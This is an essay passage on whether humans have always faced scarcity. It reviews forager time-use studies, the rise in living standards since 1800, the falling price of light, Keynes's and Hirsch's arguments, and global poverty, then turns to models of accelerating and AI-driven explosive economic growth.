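Malthus's argument starts from people who want more than they have, but the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins thought that foragers often did not. In "The Original Affluent Society", an essay in *Stone Age Economics* (1972), he argued that people can be affluent by producing a lot or by wanting little, and that foragers had taken the second way. Since they had to carry whatever they owned, extra possessions were a burden. They rarely stored food, which Sahlins took as a sign that they trusted the land to provide more.

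He supported this with records of how people spent their time. In 1948, Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur followed two Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, and found that adults spent an average of four to five hours a day getting and preparing food. Richard Lee observed a !Kung camp at Dobe, in the Kalahari Desert, for four weeks in 1964. Adults went out for food on about two and a half days a week, for about six hours each time, or about fifteen hours a week.

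Later work made foragers' lives look harder. Lee's fifteen hours left out cracking nuts, cooking, collecting firewood and mending tools. When he included these in *The !Kung San* (1979), the total came to about 42 hours a week, 17 of them spent getting food. That is still not long, since it includes chores such as cooking that an office worker does on top of a forty-hour week. The anthropologist David Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), objected that Sahlins had relied on very small samples. The Arnhem Land observations lasted two weeks or less, and one group consisted of nine adults with no children to feed. Other foragers worked much more. Kim Hill and colleagues found in the 1980s that Ache men in Paraguay spent nearly seven hours a day getting food.

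Short working hours also do not mean that life was secure. Nancy Howell, who studied the population of the Dobe !Kung, estimated that about a fifth of infants died in their first year and that life expectancy at birth was about thirty. Many of these deaths came from infection, which also killed people in better-fed societies. But the deaths fit the Malthusian model rather well, because high mortality keeps the population down and leaves more nuts and game for each survivor.

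None of these groups can represent all earlier foragers. Most twentieth-century foragers lived on land that farmers did not want, so their ancestors on richer land may have eaten better. The modern groups also traded with herders and farmers, and some could get food from missions. Sahlins's evidence supports only the claim that some people with few possessions had enough to eat and a good deal of free time, at least in ordinary seasons, but that is enough to show that people can own little without being in constant want.

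### Is scarcity a modern idea?

In *Scarcity* (2023), the historians Fredrik Albritton Jonsson and Carl Wennerlind argue that economists have treated a modern European view, in which unlimited wants face limited means, as a fact about all people. According to a review of the book, Public Discourse's *Scarcity Is about More Than the Market* (2023), they hope to recover forgotten alternatives to the word's meaning in modern economics.

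Jonsson and Wennerlind sort most of these alternatives into two traditions. Finitarians hold that nature has limits and that people should restrain their desires, while cornucopians hold that desires are endless and that human ingenuity can keep extending what nature provides. Vianna Franco (2024), in *Fredrik Albritton Jonsson and Carl Wennerlind, Scarcity*, reports that they describe Europe before the seventeenth century as mainly finitarian. Thinkers who followed Aristotle and Christian teaching valued social harmony, and strict norms restrained people's desires.

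The cornucopian tradition developed in the seventeenth century around Francis Bacon and later writers such as Nicholas Barbon, who expected science to satisfy ever-growing wants. River-Roberts notes in another review that many hoped the arts and sciences would restore the authority humanity lost when Adam and Eve ate from the tree of knowledge. David Hume and Adam Smith were more moderate and thought growth would eventually level off, with most people living comfortably. By the late nineteenth century, neoclassical economists routinely assumed that consumers were insatiable. Finitarian ideas survived among Romantic poets, and later among environmentalists who worried about where a growing economy would put its waste. Jonsson and Wennerlind also count Malthus as a finitarian, so their history includes his theory, the standard account of scarcity before 1800.

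Kevin Gardiner (2023), a reviewer who works in finance, thinks the book redefines scarcity. He writes that a hunter-gatherer may have seen the world as abundant, but that this reflected the hunter's situation and "not a natural world which really was infinite". In his view, resources are either limited or not. He adds that many of the book's societies with modest wants were imaginary.

A finite resource need not be scarce, as Robbins's example of air shows. Gardiner is right that feeling they have plenty does not give people a larger forest, but people who wanted little could have faced less scarcity in the same forest than people who wanted more.

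His other objection is more damaging, because what philosophers recommended is poor evidence of what ordinary people wanted. Jonsson and Wennerlind describe sumptuary laws, which reserved certain clothes and luxuries for people of high rank. Rulers would hardly have needed to forbid merchants' wives from wearing silk if they had not wanted to wear it. Stoll (2024), reviewing the same book, also doubts that these ideas drove events and thinks they mostly reflected their times. He points out that traditional ideas of scarcity centred on coping with periodic famine, and that most of the book's thinkers came from northern Europe. We therefore cannot learn from the book whether people in China, India or Africa thought about wants in the same way.

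### What was universal before 1800

Economic scarcity is the most plausibly universal kind, because even people with limited wants have to choose how to use their time. A !Kung woman who spent the day gathering nuts could not also spend it visiting relatives at another camp. Jonsson and Wennerlind's history counts against the idea that wants are always insatiable, but not against the idea that everyone faces such choices.

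Subsistence scarcity was very common but not universal. Most people in farming societies were poor, and a failed harvest could leave them hungry even after several good years. But English labourers in the century after the Black Death, London builders in the eighteenth century and some foragers had enough to live on in ordinary years. No society before 1800 is known to have given most of its people lasting security while its population grew freely.

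Positional scarcity is also very old, as the sumptuary laws show, but its importance has varied. Lee reported that when a !Kung hunter brought back a large animal, the others customarily mocked it as skin and bone to keep him from thinking himself better than anyone else. The need for this custom shows that the !Kung still competed for rank, but they kept that competition from dominating their lives.

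Humans have therefore always lived with scarcity only in the sense that they have always had to choose. If scarcity means hunger and insecurity, it describes the lives of most people in most farming societies, with exceptions that sometimes lasted for generations.

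## Did industrialisation already end scarcity?

Industrialisation ended subsistence scarcity for most people in rich countries and greatly reduced it elsewhere. AI therefore can't be the first technology to end scarcity in that sense, though it might end it for the people who still face it. Economic and positional scarcity both persisted after industrialisation, and competition for positional goods may have become fiercer as people grew richer.

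### Living standards since 1800

Average world income grew by about 0.02% a year between year 1 and 1800, from about $800 a year to $1,140 in 2011 dollars, according to Angus Maddison's estimates as reported by HumanProgress, a website on living standards. *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, continues his work and reports that income per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020. That is an almost fourteenfold increase, or growth of 1.3% a year.

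Poor people shared in the rise. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that about three-quarters of the world's people in 1820 could not afford adequate food, a little heating and a minimal place to live. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that the share living below the World Bank's current line of $3 per person per day fell from around 60% in 1950 to 10% today. The early figures are rough because few countries surveyed household incomes before the late twentieth century.

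Around 1800, by the usual estimates, about four in ten children died before the age of five. According to the WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. That is a little under 4% of births. UN IGME's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that both the death rate and the number of deaths have fallen by over 60% since 1990, though the decline has slowed sharply since 2015.

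A far smaller share of people now has to grow food. About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Worldwide, the share fell from 44% in 1991 (labour statistics in IndexMundi's *World*) to 26% in 2023 (the UN food agency FAO, whose figure includes forestry and fishing). That 26% is still 916 million people, many of whom work small plots by hand.

### Why population growth did not use up the gains

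Coal freed the English economy from the limits of its farmland and forests, but in a Malthusian economy a single increase in energy would only have led to more people, so the improvements had to keep coming. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, while the best gas-fired power stations now turn over 60% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) that earlier bursts of invention faded because craftsmen knew which techniques worked but not why. Once craftsmen and natural philosophers began to learn from one another, each invention made the next one easier.

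Even steady invention might have done little for living standards if population had grown as fast as output. England's population more than tripled in the nineteenth century, but the birth rate then fell from about five children per woman in the 1870s to about two in the 1930s. The world average has dropped from about five in 1950 to a little over two.

The economist Oded Galor explains this fall by the rising value of education. In the model that he and David Weil published in 2000, parents divide their time between earning a living and raising children. Once a family has enough to live on, the number of children per parent is

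n = γ/(τ + e)

where γ is the share of their time that parents give to children, τ is the share that each child needs for basic care, and e is the extra share that goes into each child's education. Suppose γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.1. If parents provide no education, each has three children, or six per couple, and the population grows fast. When technology changes quickly, old skills lose their value and education pays better. If parents respond by raising e to 0.2, they have one child each, and the population stops growing.

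Income does not appear in the formula because, in this model, a higher wage has two effects that cancel out. It lets parents afford more children, but it also raises the earnings they lose by looking after them. Families below the threshold behave as Malthus expected. When their income rises, they need less time to earn enough to subsist, and they use the time they save to raise more children.

There is some direct evidence for the trade-off. Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found that in Prussia in 1849, before the general fall in births, counties with more schooling had fewer children per woman. France fits less well, because births there began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when few children had much schooling and few adults worked in factories. Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg have shown that the decline then spread sooner to regions culturally close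 to France, which suggests that couples also copied new ideas about family size. Galor's account probably explains why small families became widespread better than it explains where they began.

### The price of light

A fourteenfold rise in income is hard to interpret, because people in 1820 could not buy most of what people buy now. The economist William Nordhaus avoided this problem by studying one thing people have always wanted, light after dark. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts that in the mid-1990s he burned 9 kilograms of wood and measured the glow with a light meter. He then bought a Roman oil lamp, filled it with sesame oil and measured that too. The wood burned for three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a brighter light.

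Nordhaus then worked out how long people had to work to buy a fixed quantity of light. The table uses 1,000 lumen-hours, which is what a candle produces in about 77 hours and a modern bulb produces in a little under an hour. The figures for 1750 BC and 1950 are converted from a series by the writer Matt Ridley, quoted by Big Think. The others are Nordhaus's, as reported by HumanProgress.

| Date | Typical source of light | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
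|---|---|---|
| Old Stone Age | Wood fire | 58 hours |
| 1750 BC | Sesame-oil lamp | 42 hours |
| 1800 | Tallow candle | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | Gas, kerosene and early electric lamps | 13 minutes |
| 1950 | Incandescent bulb | 7 seconds |
| 1992 | Compact fluorescent bulb | 0.4 seconds |

The labour needed to buy a given amount of light fell about elevenfold between the Stone Age and 1800, and about 45,000-fold in the next two centuries. Better lamps explain only part of this fall. A compact fluorescent bulb gives about 1,100 times as much light per unit of energy as a sesame-oil lamp, but an hour's work in 1992 bought some 350,000 times as much light as in 1750 BC. The remaining factor of about 300 reflects higher wages and cheaper energy.

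Nordhaus wanted to show that official price indices miss much of this progress because candles and bulbs are hard to compare. If he is right, the fourteenfold rise understates how much better off people are. But light is an extreme case. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1800, and housing in central London has not become 45,000 times cheaper.

People still pay for light because the electricity could run something else, so light remains scarce in Robbins's sense even when a fraction of a second's work is enough to buy it. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimates that the price of light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total consumption rose 40,000-fold. These estimates imply that total spending on light rose about thirteenfold.

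Economists disagree about whether this appetite has a limit. Scientific American's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost* reports research by Jeff Tsao and colleagues, who found that spending on light had stayed at about 0.7% of national income for 300 years. The British figures suggest that the share fell, because the economy grew more than fiftyfold while spending on light grew thirteenfold. Fouquet and Pearson also find that people responded most strongly to price in the second half of the nineteenth century, when a 10% fall in price led them to use about 17% more light. The response weakened quickly in the twentieth century. It seems that people can come close to having enough of one good, after which they spend the savings on others.

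### Keynes's forecast

Keynes thought people would eventually have enough goods overall. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that by 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. He suggested that a fifteen-hour week would then satisfy most people's lingering need to work.

Keynes's income forecast was good. By the Maddison Project's estimates, income per person is now a little over four times its 1930 level in Britain and nearly six times in the United States. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction "far off the mark", which is fair only for working hours. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that British and American workers worked roughly 2,300 hours a year in 1929. Americans now average about 1,800, Britons just over 1,500 and Germans about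 1,340. A fifteen-hour week without holidays would come to 780. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis found that the average American had about as much leisure in 2005 as in 1900, partly because more women had taken paid jobs and young people spent longer in school.

New wants explain much of the gap. At today's productivity, British and American workers could produce the average income of 1930 in six or seven hours a week. Hardly anyone chooses to live that way, and a taste for gadgets is only part of the reason. In 1930, about one baby in sixteen in both countries died before its first birthday, and doctors had no antibiotics. A sick person's need for penicillin became an economic demand only once somebody could make it, so the needs that people feel regardless of how their neighbours live are not the fixed target Keynes took them to be.

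Another explanation is that most workers did not get their share of the gains from rising productivity. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off took most of these gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. This may explain why a shop assistant cannot afford to work fifteen hours a week, but it does not explain the hours of the people who gained most, since they could most easily afford to work less. Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that between 1979 and 2006, long working weeks became more common among highly paid American men in particular.

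Inequality may still keep them at work in a different way. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman, comparing Americans with Germans, argued that people work longer where pay is more unequal because a promotion makes a bigger difference to their pay. On this explanation, workers are competing for their place relative to others, which growth cannot raise for everyone.

### Hirsch and the competition for rank

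Fred Hirsch made this the centre of *Social Limits to Growth*. He asked why individuals pursue economic advance so eagerly when it disappoints them once most people achieve it. He answered that a modern economy has two parts. The material economy produces goods such as food, clothes and washing machines, and rising productivity can supply them to everybody. In the positional economy, people compete for positional goods, including the best jobs. As people satisfy their material wants, they spend more of their income on this competition.

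Hirsch compared the result to a crowd watching a parade. One person can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Education works similarly when employers use it to rank applicants. If all the candidates take another degree, the same people get the same jobs several years later. The extra study may teach them something useful, but it doesn't help any of them get ahead. It still counts as growth in national income, so output can rise without anyone getting closer to what they wanted.

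This undermines the common hope that growth will eventually let everyone live as the rich do now. That hope came true for electric light and refrigerators, but it cannot come true for servants, because a society in which everyone employed a servant would need as many servants as employers.

House prices give Hirsch some support. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied fourteen rich countries from 1870 to 2012 and found that real house prices changed little until the mid-twentieth century, then rose steeply. Rising land prices accounted for about four-fifths of the increase, as one would expect if richer people were bidding for the same locations. But planning rules create some of this scarcity, because they often prevent owners from building more homes on their land.

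Evidence also suggests that comparison affects how much people work. David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite found that American women were more likely to take a job if their sister's husband earned more than their own. But rank cannot explain everything, since people also spend their higher incomes on heating, travel and hip replacements, which are worth having even if the neighbours have them too. The large gap between American and German hours suggests that institutions also matter. A worker who cuts her hours alone may lose a promotion, but she doesn't fall behind her colleagues if a law or union agreement gives them all the same holidays.

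### Who is still poor

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people live on less than $3 a day in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990, but their share of the population has not fallen since 2019. In 1820, three-quarters of the 1.1 billion people alive were in extreme poverty, which is also roughly 800 million. Industrialisation greatly reduced the proportion of people in extreme poverty without clearly reducing their number, though the poverty lines for 1820 and 2026 are not identical.

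More than half of the world's extremely poor people live in nine countries. By 2030 the World Bank expects 87% of them to be in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict or state fragility, or both. Mahler calculates that if countries continue on their present paths, the world's extreme poverty rate will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050. One reason is that fertility has fallen less in poor countries. In countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, the population is growing at nearly 2.5% a year, five times as fast as elsewhere.

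The world has the means to feed them. Giving all 811 million people the full $3 a day would cost just under $900 billion a year, roughly half a percent of world output at the same prices. Mahler finds 43 countries off course for cutting extreme poverty to 10% by 2050. The harder problem is that 33 of them suffer from armed conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. More output elsewhere, from AI or anything else, would not by itself remove these obstacles.

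Three dollars a day is also a very low standard. Some 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day, and the World Bank says most of them are one shock away from falling back into poverty. Subsistence scarcity, in the sense of this insecurity, is over in rich countries, but only about half of the world's people have escaped it.

### Was the abundance borrowed?

Environmentalists object that industrial societies became rich by using up things they cannot replace. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to argue that if population, industry and resource use kept growing as they had, growth would end within a century, probably in a sudden decline. If so, the period since 1800 would be a long version of Keynes's "golden intervals" rather than a break with earlier history.

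The usual reply is that economies use fewer resources per unit of output as they grow richer. In *More from Less* (2019), Andrew McAfee shows that the United States now uses less steel, copper and paper than it once did, although its economy has kept growing. Britain has roughly halved the carbon dioxide it emits at home since 1990, while its output has grown by about 80%. Some of this improvement comes from moving production abroad. When Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues included the raw materials used to make imported goods, they found that rich countries' use of materials had generally kept rising with their incomes.

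Total use can rise even as use per unit of output falls, as the history of lighting shows. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) reports that Tsao's group concluded that people had used so much extra light that it cancelled out almost all the energy better lamps could have saved. Since 1990 world output has roughly tripled, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds. Each unit of output therefore causes less warming than before, but overall warming depends on total emissions.

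The objection is much weaker against helping people who have gained little from industrialisation. The World Bank estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5% to global emissions. Whether rich countries can keep their gains depends mainly on replacing fossil fuels, which still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Electricity from new solar farms cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, so a replacement is at least affordable in many places.

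## Does the record of economic growth point to another break?

The world economy has grown faster and faster over the past 12,000 years, and some economists have extended that pattern into this century. Their work gives us good reason to take another acceleration seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting when one would happen, because the ancient figures are weak and growth in the richest countries has been steady for more than a century. Faster growth alone would not be a break. Economists disagree about whether past accelerations came in a few sudden jumps or as one continuous process.

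### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate set by one way of producing. Hanson took the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones from genetics, and looked for the combination of steady growth rates that best fitted two million years of data. In his preferred version, three growth modes were enough to fit the data.

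| Mode | Time for output to double | Dominant from | How far the mode raised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 580-fold so far |

The date for industry looks two centuries late, but it marks when the industrial part of the economy outweighs the older part. Hanson's formula lets neighbouring modes compete or help each other. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because both needed the same land and labour. Industry took over gradually because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. In a simpler version, which adds the modes together, industrial output doubles every 15 years. That version fits almost as well, but it needs an extra mode between 1730 and 1903 that is hard to identify.

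In Hanson's summary, each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode brings a similar speedup, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the change starts in 2041, and the economy grows by a larger factor in six years than it had in the previous two million.

Hanson had only three ratios, one of which compares early humans with the growth of animal brains. His dates are even less secure. His estimates for the arrival of the next mode range from 1963 to 2162, depending on which feature of the earlier modes he assumed would repeat. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he still forecasts a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster, but concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

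### From people to ideas and back

Hanson's modes describe when growth changed without explaining why. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation that needs no separate modes. He added to the Malthusian model the assumption that each person is equally likely to invent something, however large the population. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. Any number of farmers can use the same idea about crop rotation, so technology improves twice as fast. In a Malthusian economy, better technology supports more people, who have still more ideas. The growth rate of population should therefore rise in proportion to population itself.

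Kremer's figures broadly follow this pattern. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073% until 1600 and by about 2% in the 1960s. Over the whole period, each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The pattern has since failed. It implies that today's population of eight billion should be growing by about 4% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%, because people had fewer children as they grew richer.

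Many things have increased over time along with population, so Kremer also compared regions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more technology. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

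Kremer calculated that if technology and initial population were unrelated, the four inhabited regions would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. But the Old World also had most of the plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have given it an advantage even with fewer inventors. The comparison makes Kremer's loop plausible but doesn't show how strong it was.

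### How growth could become infinite

Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, meaning that its percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. If Y is world output, a simple way to write it is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is 0, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate.

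The increase in output each year is the growth rate times output, so

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B).

The easiest way to solve this is to follow Y^(−B), which shrinks towards zero as Y grows. By the chain rule it changes at the rate

−B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt = −B × s.

Y has dropped out of the right-hand side, so Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year. If output today is Y₀, it reaches zero after

T = Y₀^(−B) ÷ (B × s) = 1 ÷ (B × s × Y₀^B) = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

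years, and at that moment Y is infinite. With growth of 2% a year, this takes 50 years if B is 1 and 100 years if B is 0.5.

| Output compared with today | Years from now, B = 1 | Growth rate | Years from now, B = 0.5 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 2 times | 25 | 4% | 29 | 2.8% |
| 4 times | 37.5 | 8% | 50 | 4% |
| 16 times | 46.9 | 32% | 75 | 8% |
| 256 times | 49.8 | 512% | 93.8 | 32% |
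| Infinite | 50 | Infinite | 100 | Infinite |

When B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the endless series of 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on adds up to 50 years. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, begins late. When B is 1, it begins only about three years before the final date, and when B is 0.5, about seven years before.

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and playfully announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked eight years later. The equation leaves out the time inventions take to spread and the energy and materials that production uses. Any of these could bring growth down, but an equation that omits them cannot be used to predict whether this would happen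 long before the curve reaches infinity or only after the economy had become many times larger.

### Roodman's projection

David Roodman (2020), working for the American foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit this equation to economic history. Kremer had studied population, but Roodman used total output, which he thought a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

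He illustrated the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and better technology makes them twice as productive. Investing the same share of this larger output then adds four units to each stock instead of one. Each stock triples, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids such acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society spends on it.

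History is far less smooth than this, so Roodman added random shocks and ran the model thousands of times. In some runs growth exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still had not exploded by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median from the data, assuming the model is right.

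Roodman tested for that too. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and projected forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high given the earlier data, while all four of his observations since 1990 were low. Industrialisation thus looks like more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth trend, and recent growth has fallen behind that trend.

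Roodman also tried a version in which production uses up natural resources, and in it output shoots up and then collapses. He does not treat either the explosion or the collapse as a literal forecast. He concludes that an economy that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, so the range of possible futures is wide.

### How good are the ancient figures?

All three authors rely heavily on one source for the distant past, the atlas by McEvedy and Jones that Ashraf and Galor also used. McEvedy and Jones were candid about their methods, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Switching to Angus Maddison's famous series would not help much, because he also drew on the atlas for all his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

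Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this acceleration continued a much older trend, and it could equally have been a one-off change.

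A calculation with Kremer's table supports him. The table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rises from about 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 255 million, 50% higher, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%. Historians cannot rule out an error of that size, so growth may have slowed rather than accelerated.

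Kremer anticipated part of this objection. He got similar results from three other population series, and he pointed out that random errors would tend to hide his pattern. If an estimate is too low, growth over the following period looks too high, which makes small populations appear to grow fast. This is a fair answer to random error, but it helps less if the compilers filled gaps in the figures with their own ideas about how populations grow.

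In reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures between the year 1 and 1500 were too unreliable to use. He argued that discarding them mostly left the question where it stood before anyone looked at them. He thought that continuous acceleration was the simpler idea and that it fit the more reliable data after 1500, while three separate steady growth rates did not. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern in the data.

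Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Kremer's simplest model needs B to equal 1, but any value above 0 makes growth accelerate and eventually reach the same impossible infinity. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55. Garfinkel found that population data up to 1700 were compatible with values from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes both steady growth and strong acceleration, so the premodern data are not enough to choose between the two readings.

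Roodman also granted that growth may have come in bursts, and that the bursts may be over. But *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, points out that if the economy has twice shifted to a much faster mode, it might do so again. This argument is weaker than a fitted curve because it gives no date or mechanism. Garfinkel thinks the industrial change depended on coal, literacy, organised research and new institutions, and a country can acquire those only once.

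### Steady growth since 1900

The best data are the hardest to reconcile with either forecast. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, two world wars and the spread of computers. The economy became vastly larger over that time, but its growth rate hardly changed.

World growth has already fallen short of both forecasts. Hanson's preferred formula implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020. By the equation above, reaching infinity in 2047 with a B of 0.55 would have required growth of 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. Putting that rate and the same B into the equation moves the date from 2047 to about 2068.

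The economist Charles Jones proposed an explanation for the steadiness that does not require throwing out Kremer's loop. In his version, inventions get harder to find as technology advances:

growth rate of technology = g × researchers ÷ A^(1−φ)

where A is the level of technology, g is a constant and φ is less than 1. A fixed number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth. Technology can grow steadily only if the number of researchers keeps rising, and its growth rate settles at the growth rate of researchers divided by (1 − φ). If researchers increase by 1% a year and φ is 0.5, technology improves by 2% a year.

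There is good evidence that ideas have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Jones's equation is nonetheless compatible with a long acceleration before 1900. Kremer showed that if higher output leads to more people, as Malthus thought, population growth still speeds up. In an extreme case where φ is 0 and land receives a third of income, the growth rate rises with the two-thirds power of population. The two periods differ because people stopped using higher output to raise more children. While they did so, the number of potential inventors grew ever faster. Afterwards, growth depended on educating and hiring a larger share of a population whose own growth was slowing. On this account, steady growth since 1900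 is no evidence that acceleration is impossible, but it does suggest that acceleration needs something to replace the effect of output on population.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, whose history of light appears in the previous section, looked for signs that computers were becoming that replacement. His test depends on how easily firms can substitute computers and software for workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1.25, a 10% fall in the price of computing relative to wages leads firms to use about 12.5% more computing per worker, so spending on computing rises relative to wages. If the relative price keeps falling for long enough, nearly all production comes to depend on machines, which firms can use to make more machines. If the elasticity is below 1, spending on computing falls relative to wages instead, and the slow-growing supply of labour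 continues to limit output.

According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth takes off after about 70 years, even though the rate of innovation never changes. He then defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and asked whether the American economy was moving towards one.

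Four of Nordhaus's six tests were negative or unclear. Productivity growth had slowed since 1970, capital was not growing much faster than output, and he found no sign that faulty measurement was hiding an acceleration. The elasticity was too close to 1 to give a clear answer. The other two tests were weakly positive, because the share of income going to owners of capital was rising, as was the share of capital made up of computers and software. But both changes were so slow that he thought a singularity was at least most of a century away.

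His tests are a good guide to the economy he studied, but his data came from before current AI. He also assumed that the elasticity of substitution, or how easily workers can be replaced, stays roughly constant. An accounting program replaces some of a clerk's work and makes the rest more valuable. A system that could do the clerk's whole job would raise the elasticity, and decades of earlier data might show no sign of that change coming.

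### Machines in place of people

A firm that earns more can buy more machines even if people don't have more children. If machines could do what workers and researchers do, higher output would again lead to more workers, more ideas and more output. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. According to Cold Takes, he found that most standard growth models imply explosive growth once AI fully automates both research and the production of goods.

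Building more machines could by itself produce much of this growth. Suppose a machine able to replace a worker costs $50,000 and earns its owner $50,000 a year after running costs. If owners reinvest half of their earnings in more machines, the number of machines grows by 50% a year. If each machine costs $500,000, the number grows by only 5%. Whether growth becomes explosive therefore depends on how cheaply firms can build the machines as well as on how capable the machines are.

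In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu identified three ways AI could speed up economic growth. AI workers could multiply quickly, a larger number of them would produce more ideas, and automating many jobs in a short time would raise output directly. They considered nine objections, including regulation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unjustified.

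Economists disagree more about whether automating research alone would cause explosive growth. Karnofsky thinks it probably would. Trammell and Korinek review the economic models and conclude that automating production would sharply raise growth in nearly all of them, but that automating research alone might not. The answer depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

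A simple example shows why. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and doubling the efficiency of that software doubles the number of AI researchers that existing chips can run. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take less than two and a half years, and efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time, as output did in the earlier equation. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so growth in efficiency slows.

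*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several kinds of research that affect one another. Better software helps design better chips, for example, and better chips run more software. The paper adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be enough by itself. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

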